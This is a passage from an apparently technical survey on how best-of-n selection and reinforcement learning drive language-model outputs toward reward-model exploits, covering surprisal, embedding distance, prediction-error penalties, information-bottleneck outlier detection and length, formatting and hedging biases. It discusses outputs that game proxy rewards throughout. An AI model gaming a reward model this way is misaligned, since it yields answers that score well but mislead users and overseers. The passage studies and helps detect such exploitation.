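The absolute values are puzzlingly high. For their main experiments, Jinnai and colleagues list top-p sampling at 0.9 and a limit of 256 new tokens, so 5,870 nats would be at least 22.9 nats per token. But Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so any token that top-p sampling keeps must have a probability above 0.1/32,000, or a surprisal below 12.7 nats. The example probably used other settings or a different calculation, and the paper doesn't explain which. The argument that follows needs only a spread much larger than 3.86 nats, which most prompts with long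 answers should have.

### Why surprisal can move much farther than the KL divergence

It may seem odd that best-of-128 moves the distribution by less than four nats when its winners can differ from the average response by thousands. The two quantities are linked by an identity. Let q be the distribution of selected outputs. For any response,

−log p(y) = −log q(y) + log(q(y)/p(y))

Averaging over selected outputs gives

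mean surprisal = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the selected distribution. Without selection, the mean surprisal is just H(p), the entropy of the base model's outputs. Selection therefore changes the mean by H(q) − H(p) + KL. At n = 128 the last term adds at most 3.86 nats, but the entropy can rise or fall by hundreds or thousands.

If the score is the log-likelihood itself, best-of-128 on the Mistral responses returns the one with a negative log-likelihood of 627 nats, 1,227 below the mean. With the opposite score, which favors improbable text, it returns the one at 5,870 nats, 4,016 above the mean. Both procedures have the same KL divergence from the base model, 3.86 nats, if responses don't repeat.

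Such large moves require only a small KL divergence from the base model because, as with the passing programs earlier, the divergence depends only on how common the favored class is. Restricting outputs to a class that makes up 1/128 of base outputs gives a divergence of log 128, or 4.85 nats, however improbable each member is.

Real scorers are less extreme. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.1 with surprisal. By the earlier formula for shifts in a feature, best-of-128 would raise the mean surprisal in the Mistral example by about 270 nats, which is 70 times the KL divergence. A correlation of −0.1 would lower it by the same amount. But 270 nats is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so if surprisals were roughly normal, the winners' mean base percentile would rise from 50 to about 57.

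The number of candidates also limits how extreme the percentiles can get, since a winner can come from the top 1% of surprisals only if at least one candidate does. At most 15% of best-of-16 winners and 72% of best-of-128 winners can lie above the 99th percentile of surprisal. A scorer would reach these limits only if it selected a candidate from the top 1% whenever there was one.

### A trade-off between probability and reward

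One theorem might seem to imply that high-scoring outputs have to be improbable. It comes from Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, and it concerns models that developers have trained toward a reward instead of selecting their outputs. Let p be the model before this training and r the reward. The ideal result of the training is

q₊(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

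where a smaller β lets the reward pull the model farther from p, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms,

log q₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Now draw a corpus of N strings from q₊. The average of −log q₊ over a large corpus is almost always close to the entropy H(q₊). Chebyshev's inequality puts the chance of missing it by ε or more at no more than V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of −log q₊ for a single string. The corpora that come within ε form a typical set, whose members are whole corpora. Substituting the formula for log q₊ gives the proposition. With probability at least 1 − V/(Nε²),

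| average log p + (average r)/β + H(q₊) − log Z | < ε

The last two terms are constants, so the first two must add up to nearly the same total in every typical corpus. If one typical corpus has a higher average reward than another, its average log-probability under p must be lower. For transformers, the architecture of most language models, the chance of an exception provably falls exponentially with N.

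The first test used an artificial model with 1,000 possible strings. Among typical corpora, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.92. The second test used a version of Llama 2 7B trained for helpfulness, which wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Resampling these responses into many large corpora gave a correlation of −0.93.

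Among single strings, log-probability and reward were positively correlated, with a rank correlation of +0.43 in the artificial model and +0.38 with Llama. The relation reversed among groups, which is a case of Simpson's paradox.

The reversal depends on how the groups differ. If every corpus were an independent sample from one distribution, the two averages would have the same correlation across corpora as the two quantities have across single strings. In the Llama experiment, the corpora came from different sampling settings. Each contained 200,000 strings resampled from 2,000, so corpora from the same setting were nearly identical. The correlation of −0.93 therefore mainly reflects the effect of changing the settings. Higher temperatures produced text that was less probable and earned more reward.

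### Does the trade-off apply to best-of-n?

Tan and colleagues didn't test best-of-n, and they leave models trained to imitate it to future work. But the same argument works for it. When responses don't repeat and scores don't tie, a response with base percentile u by score satisfies

log q(y) = log p(y) + log n + (n − 1) log u

In a large batch of winners, the average of log p plus the average of (n − 1) log u is therefore nearly constant. The second term takes the place of r/β. Its mean over winners is −(n − 1)/n and its standard deviation is (n − 1)/n, so both are less than one nat in magnitude at every n. Surprisal in the Mistral example, by comparison, had a standard deviation of 1,039. The trade-off exists for best-of-n but would be too small to notice in practice. Reward training can move a model much farther from its starting point, so the trade-off could be larger there.

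The proposition also doesn't determine whether winners become more or less probable as n grows, because the constant contains H(q), which changes with n. The direction depends on how score and log-probability are related among the base model's responses to the same prompt. If high-scoring responses tend to be more probable, stronger selection lowers the mean surprisal. The same holds for reward training, where the derivative of the mean of log p with respect to 1/β is the covariance of log p and r under the current model.

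The correlation among single strings is therefore more relevant than the one among corpora for predicting what selection does, and it was positive. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.38 would put best-of-16 winners at about the 31st percentile of surprisal on average, so they would be more probable than ordinary outputs. This estimate is rough because the strings came from the reward-trained model and the correlation pools different prompts and temperatures.

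### Broken text can be probable and good text improbable

Researchers often use perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, to check fluency. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues tested how well this works in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). They used prompts, fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's internal activations to make models write about a given concept or to make them less toxic. They then computed the perplexity of the outputs with a separate language model and used a larger one to rate fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was zero.

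For example, of five texts produced with "carrot" as the target concept, the one with the lowest perplexity (4.29) just repeats that carrots are carrot, while the one with the highest (50.31) is a well-formed question, "What is the sound of the carrot?" After a few repetitions the next word is easy to predict, whereas a short text has little context to make an unexpected word likely. The ratio of different words to total words was a much better sign of fluency than perplexity, with a correlation of 0.81.

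None of these texts came from best-of-n, and an outside model's perplexity isn't the same as the base model's. The problem would still affect anyone who looks only for improbable outputs. A selected response that repeats itself would probably have unusually low surprisal per token for its prompt, so checking for both unusually high and unusually low values would catch it. But some good responses also have low surprisal per token, such as the bare answer "$8" in the pencil example.

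Surprisal also depends on wording as well as content. Jinnai and colleagues point out that "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." count as completely different outputs when only probabilities are considered. If two ideas are equally likely overall, but a model can express the first in 1,000 equally likely ways and the second in only one, each wording of the first has about 6.9 nats more surprisal than the wording of the second.

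Jinnai and colleagues measured how closely a response's likelihood is related to how typical its meaning is. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and represented them as points, with similar texts close together. The correlation between a response's log-probability and its distance from the center averaged between 0.04 and 0.10, depending on the version of the calculation, with a standard deviation across prompts of over 0.2. Responses far from the center were, if anything, very slightly more probable, so likelihood is a poor guide to which responses are unusual in content.

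### Penalizing improbable candidates

If exploiting outputs were improbable under the base model, a penalty on surprisal should screen them out. Jinnai and colleagues tried this by choosing the candidate with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β log p(y | x)

β is the strength of the penalty. When β is zero, the rule is ordinary best-of-n, and when β is very large, it returns the most probable candidate. The authors call the improvement over ordinary best-of-n marginal and say that most cases showed none.

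Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) report fuller results in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. They again drew 128 responses per prompt from the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, and tested five proxy rewards on three sets of prompts. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Counting ties as half a win, the penalized method's win rate against ordinary best-of-n ranged from 13.9% to 50.0% across the 15 combinations of proxy reward and prompt set, and was below 50% in 11 of them.

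When the penalty was tuned on separate prompts, with strengths from 0.0001 to 20, the smallest was best in every case. Even this may have been too strong for some scorers. In the Broadway example, the standard deviation was 1,039 nats, so a penalty of 0.0001 per nat changes the total by about 0.1. That could outweigh real differences between candidates if a scorer's values cover a narrow range. With two of the proxy rewards, both from the SteamSHP family, the penalized choice did worse than a randomly picked response on all three sets of prompts, probably because the penalty overwhelmed the score and the method mostly returned the most probable candidates. With the other three proxy rewards, the penalized choice won between 44.9% and 50.0% of the time.

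These results are evidence against using total likelihood to filter out exploits, but likelihood may still be informative, because the penalty also favors short responses. Ichihara and colleagues noticed that shorter outputs tend to have higher probabilities and tried a penalty of β divided by the response's length, which penalizes short responses more. This length penalty won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-n. The likelihood penalty may therefore have failed partly because it favored short responses, although the reward model that judged the results could itself be biased toward longer text.

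If the most probable of 128 responses are worse than random ones, as the SteamSHP results suggest, a good scorer would tend to avoid them on these prompts, and its winners might have higher total surprisals than average. The string-level correlation in Tan and colleagues' experiment suggested the opposite. Differences in length, models or prompts could explain the disagreement, so the direction of the shift probably has to be measured separately for each combination of model and scorer.

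Likelihood can help select answers when it is calibrated against known solutions. Wang and colleagues scored answers to grade-school math problems by their average log-likelihood per token under four small language models, with a separate weight for each model. They fitted the weights on 200 problems with known solutions and tested them on 1,119 others, with up to 200 candidates per problem. Selecting by the weighted score generally did better than selecting by any one model's likelihood or by the unweighted sum. But when either of the two weakest models wrote the candidates, the weight on that model's own likelihood was slightly negative, while the weight on the strongest model's likelihood was about 34 or 35. In those cases the improvement came from the answer's likelihood under a better model, and its likelihood under the model that wrote it contributed little.

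### The measurement that is missing

The most direct test is to plot the winners' surprisal percentiles against n, but the main results of these papers don't include it. Jinnai and colleagues and Ichihara and colleagues generated most of the data this requires, including 128 responses per prompt, their probabilities, and scores from both proxy and stronger reward models. For each prompt, a researcher could rank the responses by proxy reward, calculate how often each would win at a given n, and average their surprisal percentiles with those weights. Doing this with and without matching for length would show how much of any change comes from longer responses.

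The calculation should also separate winners with high true quality from exploiting ones. With one winner from each of about 70 prompts, a mean percentile of 57 would be two standard errors above 50. Detecting a 7-point gap between good and exploiting winners takes about 140 of each.

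## Distance from typical responses in embedding and reward-model features

A response's likelihood depends on its wording as well as its content, so small choices such as "I will" instead of "I'll" can add up to a large difference. If a model uses a contraction 95% of the time when one would fit, a response that avoids contractions eight times is about 17 billion times less probable than an otherwise identical response that uses them, though few readers would notice. A measure of unusual content should treat the two as nearly the same.

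### Average similarity to the other samples

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Jinnai and colleagues score each candidate by its average cosine similarity to all n candidates:

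M(y) = (1/n) Σ cos(e(y), e(y′))

Here e(y) is the embedding of y, and y′ ranges over the candidates. This is called the minimum-Bayes-risk score, a term from decision theory, because the response with the highest average similarity is the safest guess if any of the samples might be the right one. The versions with and without contractions should have almost the same score.

The score is equivalent to a distance from the center of the samples. If every vector is scaled to length 1 and m is their average, then M(y) is the dot product of e(y) and m, and

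|e(y) − m|² = 1 + |m|² − 2M(y)

Ranking responses by M is therefore the same as ranking them by closeness to the center.

Jinnai and colleagues checked this relation on the same responses whose log-probability was almost unrelated to their distance from the center. They reduced the embeddings to a few principal components, the directions in which the responses vary most, and measured each response's distance from the center in that smaller space. The correlation between M and this distance was −0.57 with two components, −0.75 with five and −0.85 with ten. But the formula guarantees a perfect negative relation with squared distance in the full space, so the correlations mostly reflect how much of the full distance a few components capture. They don't show whether readers would find the distant responses unusual. In a translation experiment that used a learned quality metric instead of the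 cosine, the correlations were weaker, from −0.39 to −0.67.

As with surprisal, a researcher can convert a winner's score to a percentile among the scores of fresh base samples, excluding each sample's similarity to itself, which is always 1.

A response's distance from the center doesn't always reflect how rare it is. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a request comply and 40% refuse, with an average similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between them. A compliant response then has an average similarity of 0.66 to all responses and a refusal has 0.54, so refusals look atypical although they are common. A half-compliant response with a similarity of 0.7 to both groups would have the highest average, 0.70, even if the model almost never writes one. Comparing each response with only its nearest neighbors would avoid this problem.

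Embeddings are also insensitive to small details that determine whether an answer is right. In the pencil example, changing "$8" to "$18" at the end of a long solution would probably move its embedding very little. If the model usually explains its work, the bare answer "$8" might be farther from the center than either long solution.

### The link to Wasserstein distance

One distribution can be turned into another by moving probability between responses. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of the amounts moved, each multiplied by how dissimilar the two responses are. Jinnai and colleagues prove that the candidate with the highest M is also the one with the smallest Wasserstein distance from the samples. As with their surprisal penalty, the distance is for a policy that always returns y. All of its probability starts at y and has to end up spread evenly over the n samples,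 so there is only one way to move it. If dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine, the distance is 1 − M(y).

Like surprisal, this distance describes a single response, not how far selection has moved the distribution. With the earlier checksum scorer, one winner might be at a distance of 0.3, but a large batch of winners spreads over the embedding space as ordinary outputs do, so the batch's distance from the base distribution is close to zero.

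Ichihara and colleagues prove that a Wasserstein penalty can guard against a certain set of scoring errors. Their proof covers a version of the method that may choose at random among the candidates, and shows that it maximizes reward under the worst case in the set. In this set, the errors on two responses can differ by at most the penalty's strength times the distance between the responses. This fits a scorer that is wrong about a whole topic or style. It fits less well when a scorer gives similar scores to a correct solution and a near-copy with one wrong digit, since the error then changes sharply over a short distance. They didn't check whether real reward models' errors belong to the set.

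### Does favoring typical responses improve selection?

Jinnai and colleagues added the score to the proxy reward and selected the candidate with the highest r(x, y) + β M(y). They tuned β on separate prompts and used Eurus, a stronger reward model, as a stand-in for true quality. Their proxy rewards correlated only moderately with Eurus scores (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). Outputs selected by the combined rule had lower proxy rewards than those selected by best-of-n, but higher Eurus scores in most settings. Ten prompts were enough to find a useful β.

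The benefit depended on how bad the proxy was. With one SteamSHP model as the proxy and a larger one as the judge, their correlation was 0.66, the best β was close to zero, and the combined rule had little or no advantage. When the correlation between proxy and judge was only 0.20 or 0.29, the best β was much larger.

The win rates in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, also judged by Eurus, were closer to even. Across the same 15 combinations of proxy reward and prompt set, the combined rule won between 49.0% and 62.2% of comparisons with best-of-n. Its win rate was above 50% in ten combinations but above 53% in only two. Both used harmlessness prompts and SteamSHP proxies whose correlations with Eurus were only 0.09 and 0.14. A simple length penalty did better than the combined rule in nine of the 15 combinations and worse in five.

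The 62.2% result is only weak evidence that best-of-n had been selecting exploits far from the center. With that proxy, a randomly chosen response beat the best-of-n winner 52.7% of the time, so selecting by the score was slightly worse than choosing at random. The most central response, chosen without any reward, beat the best-of-n winner 57.4% of the time. In all 15 combinations, the most central response did better against best-of-n than a random one did. Typical responses therefore seem to be better than average on these prompts, so giving weight to typicality would help a poor scorer even if its exploits were no farther from the center than its good winners. Neither paper's main results directly compare how far exploits and good winners are from the center.

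### Prediction error on the reward model's features

Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, measures how unusual a response is in the reward model's internal representation. A general-purpose embedding may miss the features that mislead a particular reward model.

A reward model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers, or hidden state, for every token. Yu and colleagues freeze the reward model and take the hidden state after one of its layers, usually the tenth, as a target T(x, y). They then train a second network, the predictor P, to reproduce that target on ordinary responses. The anomaly score of a new response is the predictor's squared error:

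α(x, y) = |P(x, y) − T(x, y)|²

The predictor learns patterns that are common in its training responses, so it should make larger errors on responses that lack them. The selection rule subtracts this error from the reward:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ α(x, y)

The method first rescales the reward and the penalty to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the reported experiments, λ = 0 uses only the reward and λ = 1 uses only the penalty, so the weight on the reward apparently shrinks as λ grows. The idea reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations where its predictor does badly.

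The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, and n ranged from 1 to 512. The main proxy was a preference model from the OpenAssistant project, and true quality meant whether the answer was correct. The predictor trained on up to 5,000 of the base model's responses to GSM8K training questions, without correctness labels. The experimenters then used the same predictor on MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

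| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points and nearly removed the decline in accuracy. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked best without the reward.

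The penalty also works without the reward. On GSM8K, choosing the response with the smallest prediction error reached a higher peak than best-of-n did at any n. The error must therefore carry information about which responses count as correct, in addition to any effect it has in filtering out exploits. This is similar to the minimum-Bayes-risk results, where central responses were better than random ones.

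Yu and colleagues also tried a control that used a network with random weights as the target instead of the reward model. At the best setting, λ = 0.8, the usual method reached 81.0% at n = 512, while reward alone reached 71.2% in that set of runs. The random-feature version reached 74.9%, a bit over a third of the usual method's improvement, and its peak accuracy was slightly lower than with reward alone. So the reward model's learned features matter, though random features also helped somewhat at large n.

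Making the predictor more accurate didn't help. Larger predictors roughly halved the average training error but scored 78.4% to 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the lightweight versions. The authors' explanation is that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so its errors no longer distinguish them. The differences are small, but they suggest that the anomaly score depends on the predictor's limitations as well as on the response.

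### A wrong solution that fell from 1st to 996th

The main case study is a word problem in which Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds.

The response with the highest reward among 1,000 candidates works through the problem in numbered steps. It finds David's 100 pounds correctly and restates that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. But it then uses half of David's amount in its equation, which gives Raymond 50 pounds and a difference of 50. After the penalty, this response ranks 996th. The adjusted score still includes its high reward, so its prediction error must be among the largest of the 1,000.

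The response reads like an ordinary student's solution with one slip, but it is rare by the detector's measure. The prompt asked for the final number after a marker of four hash signs, and the response ends with a plain sentence instead. Yu and colleagues say this missing format is likely the reason for the response's high error, so the slip probably didn't cause it.

They contrast it with a correct solution to a different problem, about hamsters and guinea pigs in a pet shop. That solution is short, ends with the marker and the number 45, and rises from 976th by reward to 1st after the penalty. The appendix has two more pairs, each with a wrong and a correct answer to the same question. In one pair, the wrong answer treats a monthly interest rate as annual. In the other, it counts 50 birds on each of two days, when 50 was the total for both. Both wrong answers have high rewards, large errors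 and no marker, while both correct answers have low rewards, small errors and the marker. In all three contrasts, only the wrong response lacks the marker.

### Unusual content or a missing answer marker

Yu and colleagues conclude that best-of-n finds exploits outside the familiar distribution and that caution detects them. Another explanation is that the reward model prefers ordinary prose endings, so best-of-n increasingly selects responses without the marker, and the predictor penalizes them because most of its training responses have it. The explanations overlap, since omitting a common marker is one way to be atypical, but only the first gives reason to expect caution to detect exploits that follow the format.

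Suppose 10% of the base model's responses lack the marker, and their rewards average one standard deviation higher than the rest. If rewards are normally distributed within each group, with the same spread, about two-thirds of the responses selected by best-of-512 will lack the marker. If the grader extracts the number after the marker, measured accuracy would fall sharply even if the reasoning in the selected responses got no worse.

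Several of the results fit this explanation. The authors note that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer, but some don't follow the required format, and the penalty alone would at least filter those out. This would explain why the penalty raises accuracy even without the reward. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy under reward alone fell to 1.7%. Random guessing should do much better, since many of the questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, which suggests that the selected responses often failed to give an answer in the form the grader expected.

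The result of the control with random weights fits both explanations. The reward model's features could work better because they represent reasoning, or only because they represent the ending of a response more clearly. The transfer to new benchmarks also fits both, because a preference for properly formatted answers could help on any of them.

A simple baseline would be to discard every candidate without the marker and run ordinary best-of-n on the rest. If accuracy at n = 512 then stays near its 79.3% peak, most of the decline came from formatting. The comparisons with other methods include softened selection, a random number of candidates, and a limit on how far the output distribution can move, but not this filter. A second check would be whether, among winners with the marker, the wrong ones have larger prediction errors than the correct ones. Without such checks, the GSM8K results are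 good evidence that the penalty improves this particular system, but only weak evidence that exploiting outputs in general are unusual.

### Why a general distance can miss an exploit

Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for caution in a simplified model. Each response is a random vector with normally distributed coordinates, and true quality depends on only a few directions in the space. The proxy matches true quality in those directions but also gives weight to others that have no bearing on it. Caution penalizes the size of a response's component in those other directions. As n grows, best-of-n with caution approaches 100% of the best attainable quality, while ordinary best-of-n stays below that.

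The model doesn't reproduce the decline on GSM8K. If the spurious part of the proxy is independent of true quality and has the same variance, a best-of-n winner gets about 71% of the best attainable gain at every n, so true quality keeps rising as n grows.

It also shows how hard an exploit can be to see in an overall distance. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant directions have independent standard normal values, and the proxy rewards just one of them. At n = 512, the selected responses average just over two standard deviations in that direction, which is noticeable if that direction is measured alone. But the squared distance over all 1,000 directions averages 1,000 for ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of about 45, and selection adds only about 4. With ten irrelevant directions, the same addition would be nearly one standard deviation. An anomaly measure therefore works much better if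 it discards features that the scorer doesn't use.

### Outliers after reinforcement learning

Reward models with an information bottleneck are designed to discard such features. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to compress each response into a short internal code before scoring it. If X is the text, S the code and Y the human preference, the training objective is to maximize

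I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term keeps information that predicts preferences, and the second penalizes keeping anything else about the text. When a language model began to overoptimize this reward, many of its responses appeared as outliers among the codes. The authors didn't observe this in reward models without the bottleneck, which fits the calculation above, although the bottleneck changes more than the number of irrelevant features.

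A follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the analysis to four language models and 15 datasets. It measures how far each response's code s is from the codes of the starting model's responses, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the starting model's codes and Σ is their covariance matrix, so the distance accounts for how much the codes usually vary in each direction. If the codes are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. The method flags a response when its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01, and uses the share of flagged responses to measure how severe the exploitation is. Real codes may not be normally distributed, so it is safer to check how often the method flags fresh responses from the starting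 model.

Responses that exploited the reward were clear outliers, while other responses from the trained model stayed close to the starting model's. This comparison includes all three groups needed to answer the question: ordinary outputs, optimized outputs that exploit the reward, and optimized outputs that don't. It would be stronger if the two optimized groups had similar proxy rewards. The reward is computed from the code, so an extreme reward may require an unusual code.

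The outliers came from PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the language model's weights, not from best-of-n. PPO can make a response common even if the starting model would almost never write it. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, so codes that the base model produces once in a million draws can appear at most about 512 times in a million under best-of-512. Milder outliers, such as those that make up 1% of base responses, could still account for nearly all the selected responses if the scorer prefers them.

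The labeling method also affects the result. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which responses exploited the reward, and their examples include excessive repetition and overcautious answers. A language model can recognize such problems from the text alone. It would be more likely to miss an exploit that looks like a normal good answer, so the separation between the groups may be clearest for exploits that are easy to notice anyway.

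## Changes in length, formatting and style

Length and formatting are easier to measure than distance in an embedding. A short script can count them, and the results need little interpretation.

### Features that a script can count

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measures five features of a response: its length in characters, its number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of its tokens that also appear in the prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of about 40,000 human comparisons between chatbot answers, also counts headings and list items.

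Small choices in how formatting and length are counted can change the result. One bold phrase counts as two if the markers are counted, because it has a pair of asterisks at each end. A hash sign starts a heading in ordinary text but a comment in Python, so Wang and colleagues leave out code blocks when they count formatting in answers about programming. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared the best-of-8 winners of several reward models. One model's winners averaged 712 characters and 158 tokens, while another's averaged 684 characters and 168 tokens, so which model selected longer responses depends on the unit of length.

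### How to report drift

Drift is the change in a feature's average when selection replaces ordinary sampling. For one feature and one value of n, a researcher can measure it as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw a few hundred fresh responses from the base model and compute the feature's mean and standard deviation.
2. Run best-of-n on the same prompt, subtract that mean from the winner's value, and divide by that standard deviation.
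3. Average the results over all prompts.

Repeating this for several values of n shows whether the drift keeps growing. At n = 1 the drift should be zero apart from sampling error, so that case serves as a check on the code. Matching by prompt matters because a request for an essay and a request for a capital city get answers of very different lengths. Pooling the prompts would inflate the standard deviation and make the drift look smaller than it is.

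Standard deviations are also safer than percentages. In the general-purpose part of HelpSteer3, the answers that people preferred averaged 1,803 characters and the others 1,659, a difference of 9%. They also averaged 0.123 headings, compared with 0.042 for the others, a difference of 193%. Yet both differences are about 0.1 standard deviations, because most answers have no headings and a few have many, which makes the average number of headings small relative to its spread.

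For such a rare feature, it also helps to report the share of responses that contain it. If none of the base responses to a prompt contains a heading, the standard deviation is zero, so this share is the only usable measure.

### A worked example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that length has a correlation of 0.4 with reward among responses to the same prompt, and that both are normally distributed. By the earlier formula for shifts in a feature, best-of-16 winners are on average 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71 standard deviations longer than ordinary outputs. A response of that length is near the 76th percentile for the base model. At n = 1,000, the shift is 0.4 × 3.24 = 1.30 standard deviations, near the 90th percentile.

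A single winner of average length doesn't stand out in either case. At n = 16, about 17% of winners are longer than the base model's 95th percentile, compared with 5% of ordinary outputs. A rule that flags only responses above that length would miss about five winners in six.

A batch is much easier to recognize. Suppose a tester takes one response to each of m prompts and averages their standardized lengths. Without selection, this average is close to zero, with a standard error of 1/√m. A one-sided 5% test flags the batch if the average exceeds 1.645/√m. To flag best-of-16 batches 80% of the time, the drift has to exceed this threshold by another 0.842 standard errors, which gives

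m = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.706)² ≈ 12.4

So 13 outputs are enough at n = 16, and four are enough at n = 1,000. The calculation assumes that the tester knows each prompt's base mean and standard deviation, and that selection leaves the variance of length unchanged. In this example the variance falls by about a tenth at n = 16, which makes little difference. A positive result shows only that the outputs are longer than usual, which could also happen if an instruction to give thorough answers had been added.

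### How strongly reward models favor length

A correlation of 0.4 between length and reward is lower than the early measurements and higher than the recent ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for three tasks and found correlations of 0.72 for web question answering, 0.67 for dialogue and 0.55 for technical questions. They computed these within batches of examples, not among responses to one prompt.

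*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on sets of 64 candidate responses to general instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. The correlation between length and reward had an average magnitude of 0.316 across the pooled candidates from all prompts, but only 0.10 within single prompts. A pooled correlation can be high because some prompts get both longer responses and higher rewards. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

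With a correlation of 0.10, the best-of-16 drift in the worked example falls to 0.18 standard deviations, near the 57th percentile. The tester then needs about 200 outputs instead of 13.

Fein and colleagues also ran a controlled test on GSM8K. For each problem, they took a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the same model rewrite the correct solution to an average of 477 words and checked how often each reward model still ranked it above the incorrect one. The table compares these results with the correlations within prompts. The GSM8K candidates came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model.

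| Reward model | Picks correct answer, short version (%) | Picks correct answer, long version (%) | Length correlation, AlpacaEval | Length correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

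The older model is no better than chance when the two answers have similar lengths, and it does well only when the correct one is much longer. The four newer models are biased toward shorter answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to remove the preference for longer ones.

However, the controlled test doesn't predict drift well. All three Skywork models penalize the long rewrites, yet on AlpacaEval they give slightly higher rewards to longer candidates. The rewrites are nearly three times as long as the originals and mostly add words rather than information, whereas a response that is naturally a bit longer may also contain more information. Measuring the correlation between reward and length on the base model's own responses is a better way to predict how best-of-n will change length.

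Even that correlation may not hold at every length. When Zhao and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to reward against length, reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. With such a scorer, length drift would slow once most candidates are longer than 100 tokens.

### Formatting, hedging and familiar style

Shinoda and colleagues measured other biases by splitting the pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, according to whether the better answer has more or less of a feature. One 7B reward model, FsfairX, picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. The gap was similar for paragraphs (93.2% and 75.6%) and exclamation marks (90.8% and 71.1%). Differences in difficulty between the two groups of pairs could explain some of these gaps, but probably little of the one for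 length, since a 70B reward model scored 96.7% and 95.7% on the same split. The results for bold text are unreliable, since every model scored exactly 66.67% or 100% when the better answer had less of it, which suggests there were only a few such pairs.

A cleaner design varies the style and keeps the content fixed. RM-Bench, another test set, has concise, verbose and heavily formatted versions of the same correct and incorrect answers. The correct and incorrect answers may differ by a single word. Wang and colleagues used it to test a reward model trained on their English data. When both answers were concise, the model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was verbose and to 54.9% when it was also formatted. The accuracy of a second reward model, trained on their multilingual data, fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3% and then 76.7%.

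The training data may explain the difference. Annotators' preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than the others in the English subsets, but only 4% longer in the multilingual one. (People's own preference for length and formatting is a separate matter from the reward model's.)

Hedging has a larger effect than most formatting. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer to a question, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. If a base model hedges in only some of its responses, best-of-n with these scorers should return hedged answers less often than the base model does, even when the doubt is justified.

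Reward may also depend on which model's writing a response resembles. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues computed how much more probable a response was under that model than under the other nine, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but responses that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this may reflect quality, because the responses came from 24 different models and text that resembles a good model's output may be better.

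### The length of actual best-of-n outputs

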